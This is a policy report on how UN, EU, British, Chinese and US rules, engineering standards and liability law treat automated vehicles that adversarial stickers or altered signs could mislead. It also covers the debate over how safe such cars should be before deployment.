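On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that sets international vehicle standards, adopted two texts on automated driving systems. Their technical content is largely the same, but they belong to different treaties.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for national law under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the UN vote establishes the regulation, and each country then begins its own process to adopt all or part of it. A country that decides it can't do so must explain why in writing.

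UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement used by the European Union, Japan, South Korea and others, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. The regulation binds the countries that apply it. According to Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, these countries also recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer that gets a vehicle approved in one can sell it in the rest.

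Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force as of December 2026, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would probably enter into force in about a month. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the treaty's members on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect at the end of January 2027. For now, neither text by itself obliges a carmaker to do anything.

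Both texts cover Levels 3 to 5. A separate UN regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, covers driver assistance systems, which it describes as ones that "support – but do not replace – a driver". Under international rules, the driver of a Level 2 car is therefore responsible for catching the mistake, which is also what Tesla said in response to the sticker test.

### A safety case instead of a fixed test

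The UN texts rely mainly on the safety case and set no single pass mark. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car stops at every stop sign in its operational design domain. It might then argue that either the camera or the map will reveal each sign in time, and support this with evidence from simulation, track tests and driving on real roads.

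An assessor could ask what happens when stickers cover a sign that went up after the last map survey. But the manufacturer writes the safety case, and the assessor may never consider a hazard that the manufacturer leaves out.

The manufacturer must also run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, deciding what to do about them and checking that the measures work. Auditors examine this system throughout the product's life. They can confirm that the company has a sound way of deciding whether stickers pose a risk, but this doesn't guarantee that a sticker won't fool the car.

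Assessors can run tests of their own. Draft guidance proposed by the European Commission, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let them choose situations inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain, and use simulation. Under that proposal, an assessor could put a taped speed limit sign on a test track but would not have to. GlobalAutoRegs also records that the United Kingdom pointed out a more basic problem in September 2026: some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching instructions for assessing them.

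The guidance explains the regulations without adding duties. It is unfinished, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for its possible adoption.

This flexible approach has advantages over a fixed test with one sticker, which would soon be out of date and which manufacturers could train their software to pass. AAMVA (2026), the association of American motor vehicle administrators, supported the emphasis on performance over prescriptive rules. But much depends on how demanding each assessor is. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement by the international motoring federation, called the rules a beginning, not a "definitive validation of this technology".

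### The "competent and careful" human driver

Both UN texts require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This is a higher standard than Waymo's human benchmark, which includes drunk and distracted drivers.

The texts don't prescribe a way to measure it. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let the manufacturer choose a method if it explains the choice. The manufacturer could compare the system with a reference driver, using data on a suitable group of real drivers, or examine how the system behaves. The draft doesn't favor either approach.

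That choice could decide whether an adversarial change counts at all. A car that accelerates towards 85 mph because of a piece of tape fails if it is judged by its behaviour, since a competent driver who knows the road would not do so, but the same car might pass easily if it is judged by total crashes. Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. Using Waymo's own figures of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers, attackers could have caused about 310 additional injury crashes in those six months before the fleet's average became as bad as the human one. The limit would be lower if the fleet were compared with a competent and careful driver, but a fleet that is very safe in ordinary traffic could still pass despite a weakness that only an attacker would exploit.

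Another proposal, from SAE International, could have a similar effect. It would treat a performance problem found after deployment as an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity make it one within the car's declared domain, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A weakness that nobody has yet exploited has a frequency of zero, which is a poor guide to what happens after someone publishes a pattern that exploits it.

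The strongest basis for saying that safety rules cover adversarial changes is probably the duty to prevent foreseeable harm. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the safety goal as preventing "reasonably foreseeable and preventable fatalities or injuries". Researchers have published attacks on sign recognition since 2017, so a manufacturer could hardly call them unforeseeable. It could more plausibly argue that no known method would have prevented a particular attack.

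### Faults, fallback and interference

*UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) explains that the UN texts require the system to respond safely to normal, critical and failure situations. If the system can't continue, it must reach a mitigated (or minimal) risk condition. A British paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lists five reasons for doing so: collisions, faults, remote termination, leaving the operational design domain and a failed handover to a person. None of these applies when the software accepts a false lane with high confidence.

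Rules on sensor faults have the same gap. In February 2026, China submitted a proposal on sensor failures for the guidance, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. But a camera that takes a clear picture of a sticker has not failed, because the error occurs when the perception model interprets the picture.

The texts also require safeguards against foreseeable misuse. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) gives the example of a safeguard that disables the manual controls while the system is driving. This protects against mistakes by the people in the car, but not against a stranger who uses tape to misdirect it.

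Manufacturers must report critical events promptly, send follow-up reports within 30 days where required and submit safety data every year. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, emergency manoeuvres, driving outside the operational design domain, unauthorised modifications and cybersecurity incidents among the reportable events. If a sticker caused a crash, the manufacturer would have to report the crash, but the report might not mention the sticker if nobody had looked for it.

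A proposed definition of a cybersecurity incident would make a sticker less likely to count as one. The draft recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would cover "Any cybersecurity threat identified to safety relevant ECU" (an electronic control unit, one of the car's computers) and delete a broader example, "ADS control channel manipulated". A sticker leaves every control unit working as designed, so a manufacturer could reasonably decide it had no incident to report.

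Other duties may make cars easier to deceive. Draft guidance would require the car to have a strategy for following instructions from police and other road-safety agents, including written signs and messages on light bars. This requirement is sensible, but a system that reads such messages with a vision-language model may also follow a forged one. The draft lets manufacturers use remote staff instead, so a person would interpret the sign. The regulations also forbid unreasonable disruption of traffic, so a manufacturer can't make its cars stop whenever the system is uncertain.

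A new UN working group has until January 2029 to propose amendments. Japan has asked it to consider end-to-end driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs, summarising Japan's paper, says investigators may find it hard to establish why such a system made a mistake. It also says these systems depend less on detailed maps, which lowers costs but removes one of the better checks on a false lane. The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI through manufacturers' internal procedures, with no AI tests for particular products. If the UN adopted that approach, a compulsory test with altered signs would be harder to introduce.

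### The European Union, Britain and China

The EU has a binding approval procedure for driverless vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets out the performance requirements, tests and documents that a manufacturer needs. The current consolidated version dates from March 2026. In a recital, the Commission explains that the documents must demonstrate a system "free of unreasonable safety risks" in "the relevant scenarios". As with the UN texts, the procedure covers adversarial changes only if they are among those scenarios.

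As adopted in 2022, the regulation also gave an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the 3/n rule used earlier for crash records, a fleet would have to run for 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate that rate. At an average of 30 km/h, that is 900 million kilometres, about twice the distance Waymo's driverless cars have covered. Manufacturers may use other measures instead.

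Another EU law, the AI Act, was adopted in 2024. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to protect them, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", and it names adversarial examples. But the Act largely exempts vehicles, which have their own approval law, so this duty does not yet apply directly to cars. The Commission only has to take these requirements into account when it writes future rules for automated vehicles.

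In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise a vehicle that can drive itself "safely and legally". The Act defines legal driving as driving with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction", so running an altered stop sign could count against a car even if nobody got hurt. Ministers must publish a statement of safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to improve road safety overall.

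Gardner noted in July 2026 that Britain still had to develop secondary legislation on approval, authorisation, operator licensing and monitoring. The Act also provides for independent inspectors to investigate what caused incidents rather than assign blame. They might be more likely than ordinary crash investigators to examine the signs and road surface for tampering.

China is preparing its own rules based on the UN work. Its delegate told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the national regulation followed the draft global one, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Those provisions could include specific tests, though not necessarily tests with altered signs. China also has a mandatory cybersecurity standard for vehicles, GB 44495-2024, whose technical requirements cover external connections, communications, software updates and data. These are all ways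 into the car's computers, but a sticker can misdirect a car without any such access.

### The United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no agency approves a car before it goes on sale. NHTSA reviewed 81 of these standards to see how they could apply to automated vehicles. They were designed for cars with human drivers and cover things like brakes, lights and crash protection. Inside Global Tech noted in May 2026 that no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force.

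NHTSA's exemptions for unusual vehicles don't address whether a false sign could mislead a car's software, because NHTSA has no standard on that. In August 2025, for example, it exempted Zoox's robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals, from several standards so that the company could demonstrate the vehicle on public roads. That exemption dealt only with equipment that the standards assume a driver needs.

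NHTSA is planning a rule on assessing the performance of automated driving systems (RIN 2127-AM99). It is also rewriting its voluntary guidance, and on 31 July 2026 it opened a docket for comments, which people can submit for a year. The 15 possible chapters that GlobalAutoRegs lists include safety cases, roadworks, remote assistance and testing methods. None has cybersecurity or deceived sensors in its title, although either subject could fit under testing or behaviour. NHTSA's 2017 guidance had a separate section on cybersecurity.

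NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), another voluntary document, contains the clearest American statement on the subject. It advises manufacturers to consider the manipulation of sensor signals, and its examples include "road sign modification" and "excitation of machine learning false positives", which cover both hiding and appearing attacks. But it advises them only to consider the risk, and they can ignore that advice without breaking any rule.

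NHTSA can require a recall when a defect creates an unreasonable risk, even if the car meets every standard. Waymo's recalls over roadworks and school buses rested on this kind of duty. In enforcement guidance from 2016, NHTSA said that a cybersecurity weakness may be a safety defect before anyone has exploited it, depending partly on how much expertise and equipment an attack would need. By the same reasoning, NHTSA could act on a convincing demonstration of an adversarial change without waiting for an injury. It would still have to show that a camera's vulnerability to such changes is the same kind of weakness as a flaw that lets in a hacker.

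Federal reporting rules mainly cover crashes. In 2026 NHTSA sought to renew them for three years, with changes meant to reduce the burden on companies and focus on the most safety-critical information. A car that follows a false lane and returns to its own without hitting anything would probably not appear in these reports. The UN system could capture such an event if the car made an emergency manoeuvre.

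States decide who may operate driverless cars on their roads. California's deployment rules, first issued in 2018, required manufacturers to certify that their vehicles met industry standards for resisting cyber-attacks, unauthorised intrusions and "false vehicle control commands". The surrounding words suggest that the last phrase refers to hacking, though in ordinary English it could also cover a sign that orders a car to turn left. A 2025 Texas law requires companies to get state authorisation and to declare, among other things, that their cars can reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails.

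A state can respond faster through a permit than through a new safety standard. In November 2026, California used Waymo's permit to bar the company's cars from motorways after they had entered closed lanes. The state could presumably do the same if someone found a sticker that reliably sent cars into oncoming traffic.

### Between safety and cybersecurity

Manufacturers rely on engineering standards to show that they have met these general duties. The standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, but a court may treat them as evidence of what a careful company does. Several address part of the risk that a small physical change will misdirect a car.

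| Document | What it covers | Does it cover a worn lane line? | Does it cover a sticker meant to fool the car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software | No | No |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from the limits of a system that is working as designed | Yes | It covers the weakness but excludes cybersecurity threats |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Threats to a vehicle's electronic systems | No | Arguably |
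| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety-related errors by AI components | Yes | It covers the weakness |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for a whole autonomous vehicle | Yes | Yes, if the developer treats it as a hazard |

ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety, addresses hazards caused by broken components and programming mistakes. A perception model that misreads a sticker has neither fault, because it has processed the image as its training led it to.

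ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that remain when everything works as designed. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or worn paint, that expose a limitation in the system. They try to identify unknown hazards and then reduce the risk. A sticker works the same way, but cybersecurity threats are covered in other documents.

ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for vehicle cybersecurity, is the obvious one to apply to these attacks. Under it, engineers list what an attacker might want to do, work out how, and rate both the harm and the difficulty. The difficulty depends on the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment that the attack takes. A false sign looks easy by these criteria, because anyone can reach the roadside and a printer costs little. Hiding a real sign from production cars has proved much harder, so a careful assessment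 would rate the two threats very differently.

Under the standard, the company may avoid the risk from each threat it finds, reduce it, share it with someone else or accept it, as long as the company records its reasons.

Many countries require vehicle cybersecurity through UN Regulation No. 155, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024. The official text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A camera is an electronic component, but it isn't clear that tape on a signpost counts as a cyber threat to it.

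An annex lists threats that manufacturers must assess, including "Interference with short range wireless systems or sensors" and manipulation of the information that a sensor collects. Its example of manipulation is someone using a magnet to tamper with a gearbox sensor. A sticker also manipulates what a sensor collects, without touching the car. Manufacturers must also assess "any other relevant risk". An approval authority could use these passages to demand an analysis of adversarial changes, and they are probably the strongest basis for that demand in any current binding vehicle rule. A manufacturer could reply that every example involves interference with the vehicle or its signals, not its surroundings.

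ISO/PAS 8800, a safety specification published in 2024, partly closes the gap. It applies the ideas of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components, including the choice of training data and the testing of robustness. UL 4600, an American standard, covers the complete vehicle and calls for the developer to argue that it has dealt with every relevant hazard, whatever the cause. A sticker that misdirects the car is therefore easiest to cover under UL 4600, but the standard sets no pass mark for resisting one.

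Later guidance links safety and cybersecurity more closely but still treats them as separate fields. BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems* describes a document on designing and testing Level 3 and Level 4 systems that also "outlines cybersecurity considerations". The document exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it was published, which would include most of today's driverless taxis.

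Safety and security teams may each leave the problem to the other. Safety engineers may classify the sticker as an attack, while security engineers see no intrusion and classify it as a limit of the car's perception. A manufacturer can avoid this by making one team responsible for every misleading scene, deliberate or not.

### Is tricking a robot hacking?

Altering a real traffic sign is usually an offence, whatever kind of car passes it. California's Vehicle Code forbids people to deface an official sign or "attach any material or substance to" it without authority, which clearly covers a sticker. Prosecutors can also bring manslaughter charges over a missing sign, as they did in the Tampa case, without needing a law about computers.

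The law is less clear on false signs. California also bans unofficial signs that imitate or resemble an official one, or that attempt to direct traffic. A roadside notice ordering cars to turn left probably falls under the ban. But the law doesn't specify whether resemblance is judged by people or by software, so it may not cover a picture that people see as graffiti and software classifies as a speed limit sign.

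In English law, section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to put something on a road or interfere with traffic equipment when the danger would be "obvious to a reasonable person". This test is hard to apply to an adversarial change, which is designed to look harmless to people. However, the section also takes into account what the accused knew, so an attacker who had tested the pattern could not rely on its harmless appearance. The Automated Vehicles Act provides for a more serious offence when such interference leads an automated vehicle to kill or seriously injure someone.

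Anti-hacking law might apply too. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), by University of Washington law professor Ryan Calo and colleagues, examines this question. Three of its authors had also worked on the stop-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues. Its main example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US federal law. Among other things, the act punishes anyone who knowingly causes "the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorisation.

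A prosecutor could argue that a sticker transmits information to the car's computer through the camera, and that a false lane on the internal map damages the integrity of its data. The defence would reply that the attacker never entered the computer, which processed a picture of a public road as its makers designed it to. Calo and colleagues concluded that the law was uncertain and that this was harmful. A broad reading could criminalise people who confuse a machine in trivial ways, perhaps even the man in the stop-sign T-shirt, and could deter researchers from testing cars. A narrow reading could fail to cover serious attacks and give companies less reason to defend against them.

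Deliberately causing a crash is a serious crime under ordinary law, whether or not the attack also counts as hacking. That classification matters more for researchers, for attacks that cause no injury, and for deciding whether a manufacturer's cybersecurity duties apply.

### Who pays after a crash

The attacker is liable for the harm but may be unknown or unable to pay. An injured person would then seek compensation from the manufacturer, the operator or the road authority.

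In American product liability cases, courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The published attacks make tampering foreseeable, so the dispute would probably be over whether such a design was available. If a competitor's car rejected the same false lane by checking its map, the injured person would have a strong argument. The manufacturer would have a better defence if every known system would have followed the false lane. The manufacturer might also argue that the attacker's crime was the real cause, but American courts have often rejected this argument where the defendant should have guarded against that kind of crime.

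A 2024 EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defect and a third party's act together cause harm, the manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced. The victim still has to show that the car was defective, and courts will have to decide whether a car is defective if it fails to resist a sticker designed to misdirect it.

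Britain has made it simpler for victims to claim compensation. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, so an injured pedestrian would not have to prove how a neural network misread a sign. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

Road authorities are harder to hold responsible. In California, an injured person generally has to show that a public body created the danger or had notice of it in time to act. If no one reported the danger, it must have existed long enough, and have been "of such an obvious nature", that the body should have discovered it. A missing stop sign can meet that test, but an adversarial change may stay in place for months because it looks like dirt or graffiti to inspectors. English law restricts some claims further. In *Gorringe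 v Calderdale* (2004), the House of Lords held that a highway authority's statutory duty to maintain the road did not extend to providing warning signs or markings.

If a driverless car detects that a sign doesn't match its map and its operator reports the mismatch, the road authority can no longer say it had no notice. The operator would have notice too, and would find it hard to explain why it kept sending cars past the same spot.

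## Should deployment wait until the weakness is fixed?

Nobody knows how to build a self-driving car that no small physical change can mislead, so waiting for one would probably mean waiting indefinitely. If driverless cars are much safer than human drivers in ordinary traffic, waiting would lead to more deaths. But a low average death rate doesn't make every kind of crash acceptable, and it doesn't measure how many people an attacker might kill. The argument that deployment saves lives is also much weaker for driver assistance.

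### The cost of waiting for nearly perfect cars

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made the best-known case for early deployment in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

In simplified form, their model calculates the lives saved in a given year as

miles driven × automated share of those miles × (human death rate − automated death rate)

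RAND explains that the model's users supply the assumptions about how fast the cars will spread and improve; the model does not predict this. Users also supply other assumptions, such as how much driving will grow and how safe ordinary cars will be in the future. Kalra and Groves tried 500 combinations, and RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them in detail.

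| | Early introduction | Delayed introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Nearly perfect (about 90% better) by | 2035 | 2040 |
| Automated cars drive 80% of all miles by | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, the delay leads to about 520,000 more deaths. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term under every combination the researchers explored, and in the short term under nearly all of them, according to passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

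The faults of the first cars barely affect the result, because few people own one while the cars are only slightly safer than human drivers, and the cars are nearly perfect by the time they are common. A rule against any car that a sticker could misdirect would be even stricter than the 90% threshold, so the argument applies more strongly to it.

Kalra and Groves expect the cars to improve faster if they are on the road, because the software learns from the situations it meets. This works for roadworks and cyclists, which a fleet meets every day, but it works badly for adversarial changes. If almost nobody attacks the fleet, the software will learn almost nothing about misleading stickers from another billion miles, and engineers can study those on a closed track without exposing the public. Early deployment may save lives for other reasons, but we shouldn't expect it to fix this weakness.

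A 10% threshold is also hard to apply, because someone has to establish that a car has reached it. Suppose human drivers cause R = 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles and the car's true rate is 10% lower. For the difference to stand out from chance with 95% confidence, the fleet must drive roughly n miles, where

0.1 × R × n = 1.645 × √(0.9 × R × n)

The left side is the number of deaths avoided, and the right side is the margin for random variation. The required distance is about 20 billion miles, or 75 times what Waymo's cars have driven without a human driver. A car that is far safer than people needs far fewer miles.

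Kalra herself did not defend the 10% threshold without reservation. She told RAND that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all, and that the right threshold was probably "somewhere in between" slightly better than average and nearly perfect. A well-publicised attack could provoke such a backlash. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, and stated that this had not influenced the work.)

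### What an average can hide

The main critics of this reasoning accept that automated cars should cause no more harm overall than human drivers, a condition specialists call a positive risk balance. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, consider this condition necessary but insufficient.

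In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that every car in the United States becomes automated overnight and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. But in this scenario, every victim is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Koopman uses the scenario, which he doesn't expect to happen, to show that people care about who dies and how, as well as how many.

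One objection is that self-driving cars may move risk from one group to another. Koopman and Widen quote an example from the researcher Noah Goodall, in which automated cars kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, who may never have ridden in such a car.

The other objection concerns negligence. Courts judge drivers by what they did in the incident at issue. Koopman and Widen write that a person who has saved 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide", and they want to hold software to the same standard. A driver who steered into oncoming traffic because of a few stickers on the asphalt would get no credit for years of careful driving.

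Two official ethics groups have also set conditions beyond a good average safety record. The German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) said the cars should be licensed only if they have a positive balance of risks. Once a car meets that condition, risks that technology can't avoid are no reason to keep it off the road. But under a separate rule on attacks, including those that exploit "innate system weaknesses", the commission considered automated driving justifiable only if such attacks would not do enough harm to permanently destroy people's confidence in road transport. By that standard, a few isolated crashes caused by stickers might be tolerable, but a long series would not be.

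The commission also considered why someone should accept a system that might kill them. It discussed programming cars to keep the number of victims low, and compared this with vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk but harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. The same reasoning could justify deploying a car that someone might attack, provided that the car lowers the risk for people both inside and outside it.

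The European Commission's expert group was stricter. In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy et al., 2020), it recommended that no category of road user, such as cyclists or pedestrians, should face more risk than from conventional driving. Each new model and each update would have to meet this condition, so a company couldn't offset one bad update with the good record of its other cars. It also couldn't count cleaner air or less congestion as compensation for injuries. The group also suggested that cars might give extra room to people who suffer more than their share of harm on today's roads.

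The best reply is that such rules can lead to more deaths. In Goodall's example, a rule against any increase in pedestrian deaths would block a change that saves 900 people on balance, and those people have as strong a claim to protection as the pedestrians. The result also depends on how many groups regulators divide the public into. If they compare 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level, they should expect about one to look worse off by chance.

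Koopman writes that public acceptance may begin with cars that save somewhat fewer lives but meet his other conditions. These include driving defensively, obeying road rules unless there is a good reason not to, following safety and security standards, and never driving in a way for which a person could lose their licence. Once a car meets all the conditions, he sees no reason to wait for perfection.

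His position is most convincing when a company knows about a pattern of crashes and could prevent it at reasonable cost. A good average safety record doesn't excuse an operator that has learned which marks send its cars into the wrong lane and keeps driving them past those marks. His position is less convincing when nobody yet knows how to remove the weakness.

### One flaw across a whole fleet

The cars in a fleet share their software, so one problem can affect all of them at once. Koopman and Widen give as examples a faulty update, an overloaded mobile network and a power cut that disables traffic lights. Forecasts based on past crashes can be badly wrong if they treat such failures as independent. Deliberate attacks are even harder to forecast, because an excellent crash record may only mean that nobody has attacked the cars yet.

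Defenders of deployment can answer that roads have always been easy to sabotage. Anyone can drop a heavy object from a bridge and endanger the cars below, whether a person or a computer is driving. If people rarely do this, that is presumably because few want to kill strangers and the threat of prison deters some of those who do. Both reasons should also apply to using stickers to misdirect self-driving cars.

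Physical attacks also spread more slowly than hacking. Someone has to visit each site to put up a mark, perhaps in view of the cameras on passing cars. Once the operator notices a problem, it can reroute the fleet. An attacker would struggle to kill many people at one junction before then.

This is a good answer for ordinary vandals, who have easier ways to cause trouble, but a weaker one for someone who plans carefully. A dropped brick is obviously a crime as soon as it hits. Someone who leaves a patch that looks like dirt is deterred less, because they can be far away when a car reaches it and investigators may never recognise the patch as the cause. An organised group could also prepare many sites in advance and use them all on the same day, before the operator had time to react.

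### How many deaths would cancel the gain?

Suppose human drivers cause 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles and automated cars cause 0.6 on the same roads. Over 10 billion miles, human drivers would cause 120 deaths and automated cars 60, so attacks on automated cars would have to kill 60 people over that distance to cancel the lives saved.

In general,

break-even number of deaths = (human rate − automated rate) × distance

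The rates in this sum are illustrative, and the answer changes a lot with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Human deaths per 100 million miles | Automated deaths per 100 million miles | Distance in miles | Attack deaths that cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1.2 | 0.6 | 10 billion | 60 |
| Cars only 10% safer | 1.2 | 1.08 | 10 billion | 12 |
| Cars 90% safer | 1.2 | 0.12 | 10 billion | 108 |
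| Comparison with more careful drivers | 0.8 | 0.6 | 10 billion | 20 |
| Much smaller fleet | 1.2 | 0.6 | 200 million | 1.2 |

The last distance is roughly what Waymo's cars now drive in a year. At that scale, the cars would save about one life a year, so two deaths from attacks in a year would more than cancel the gain. Pausing the fleet for a year would directly lead to about one more death. In Kalra and Groves's argument, the much larger fleets that might follow would save most of the lives, so the harm from a pause depends mainly on whether it delays that growth.

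For a large fleet, it would take 1,200 separate attacks to cause 60 deaths if one attack in 20 killed one person. But a single coordinated attack could change the result. A 5% chance of an attack that kills 500 people adds 25 expected deaths, which still leaves a gain in the starting example, while a 15% chance adds 75, which more than cancels that gain.

The sum also holds only if every automated mile replaces one driven by a person. If only 8 billion of the 10 billion do, the gain falls from 60 lives to 36. If only 5 billion do, the gain is zero even without any attacks. Koopman warns that cheap robotaxis could create extra traffic and draw passengers away from public transport, which is safer. He would rather count deaths per person than per mile. Robotaxis also drive many miles empty, but some of those miles replace the ones human taxi drivers cover between fares. Any new trips also have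 value for the people who take them.

Some attacks would replace other crimes. A person who set out to kill strangers with false lane markings might otherwise have used a brick, so only the additional deaths count against the cars. However, the death count leaves out people whom attacks injure but don't kill.

It also ignores consent. Passengers choose to ride in a driverless car, but the cyclist in the next lane has no such choice. In a UT Austin survey, three in four Americans thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport. But nobody asks cyclists whether they accept human drivers either. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2018 study which found that pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated vehicles more favourably than regular drivers did, so we can't assume that people outside the cars would refuse the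 risk.

Road users can't consent or refuse individually, so someone has to decide for all of them. According to the UK government, Britain's Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, concluded that the acceptable level of safety is essentially a political question for ministers.

### Mistakes that only a machine would make

Some of the tricks in this debate would also fool an attentive person. If a stop sign is missing and nothing else reveals the junction, a careful driver may go straight through. It would be strange to ban a machine for a mistake that careful people also make. Mobileye relied on this argument when it replied that a human could have misread the speed limit sign McAfee had altered with tape. Britain's legal standard of a careful and competent driver leads to the same comparison.

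The argument does not apply to changes that only machines misread. No attentive driver would have followed the stickers that led the Tesla towards the oncoming lane. People also make mistakes that software doesn't, such as driving drunk, and the two kinds of mistake may offset each other. But this is the argument from average safety again, and it depends on the numbers in the sum above.

A human driver might also misread the taped sign, but that only partly excuses the car, because few drivers would then accelerate to 85 mph on that road.

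Errors that only machines make are harder for other people to guard against. A pedestrian may notice that a driver is looking at a phone, but can't know that a car is about to mistake a dirty patch for a lane. People who see a mark that looks harmless also have no reason to report it. This is a reason to treat these errors more strictly than ordinary ones, even though an odd cause doesn't make a crash any worse for its victim. But it doesn't show that a single such error should keep a fleet off the road.

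Human drivers' weaknesses should not excuse every crash by a self-driving car. Koopman would ask whether the car could reasonably have avoided the crash, whoever was to blame. If a stop sign is missing at a junction but the car's map or lidar could have revealed the danger, it is a poor defence that a person would have crashed there too.

### How safe people want the cars to be

Surveys suggest that most people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. One group considered traffic risks from human-driven cars, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and the other considered the same risks from self-driving cars. They compared the levels of risk that equal shares of each group would accept and found that self-driving cars had to be four to five times as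 safe as human-driven cars to be tolerable. Half of the respondents wanted a risk about 100 times lower than the current one.

The result was similar in South Korea. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, found an average ratio of 5.5 for fatal risks there and 4.7 in China. The ratios for injuries were lower, at 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China. In a further experiment, 292 Chinese students imagined taking a taxi that was exactly as safe as the average human driver. Those who imagined a self-driving taxi were less willing to accept the risk, mainly because they trusted it less.

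Stated demands like these are a poor guide to the risks people actually take. Half of the Korean participants said they would accept human-driven cars only if they killed no more than about 1 person in 100,000 a year. The actual rate was 8.5 per 100,000, and people still used the roads.

In studies of 4,566 people, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (*How safe is safe enough?*, 2021) traced the high safety demands on self-driving cars to two biases, both of which proved hard to change. One is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine's decisions. The other is people's tendency to think they drive better than average, which makes a car that beats the average driver seem like no improvement.

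A growing safety record does not seem to have persuaded people either. In an October 2025 Gallup poll, 58% of Americans thought roads would be safest if all or most cars had human drivers, and 19% if all or most were driverless (James, *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*). In 2018 the figures were 47% and 28%. Only one American in ten had ridden in a driverless car.

If regulators adopted the public's standard that self-driving cars be five times as safe as human drivers, it would leave much less room for deaths from attacks. Human drivers cause 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or 120 in 10 billion miles, so a self-driving fleet could cause at most 24 over that distance, from all causes. The cars in the starting example, with 60 deaths, would fail even without attacks. A safer fleet with 20 deaths from ordinary crashes would exceed the limit if attacks caused five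 more, although attacks would have to kill 100 people before the fleet became as deadly as human drivers.

Regulators can't dismiss that limit as irrational. Liu and colleagues argue that admitting cars only slightly safer than people could backfire, because the remaining crashes would put people off using them, which is close to Kalra's worry. But enforcing the limit strictly would keep off the road a fleet that would save many lives. A quick survey is also a weak basis for this choice. Britain has tried a slower method. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* uses deliberative research to explore what people make of the "careful and competent" standard. The researchers, Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues, recommended more work on how to explain the standard to the public.

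### Driverless fleets and driver assistance

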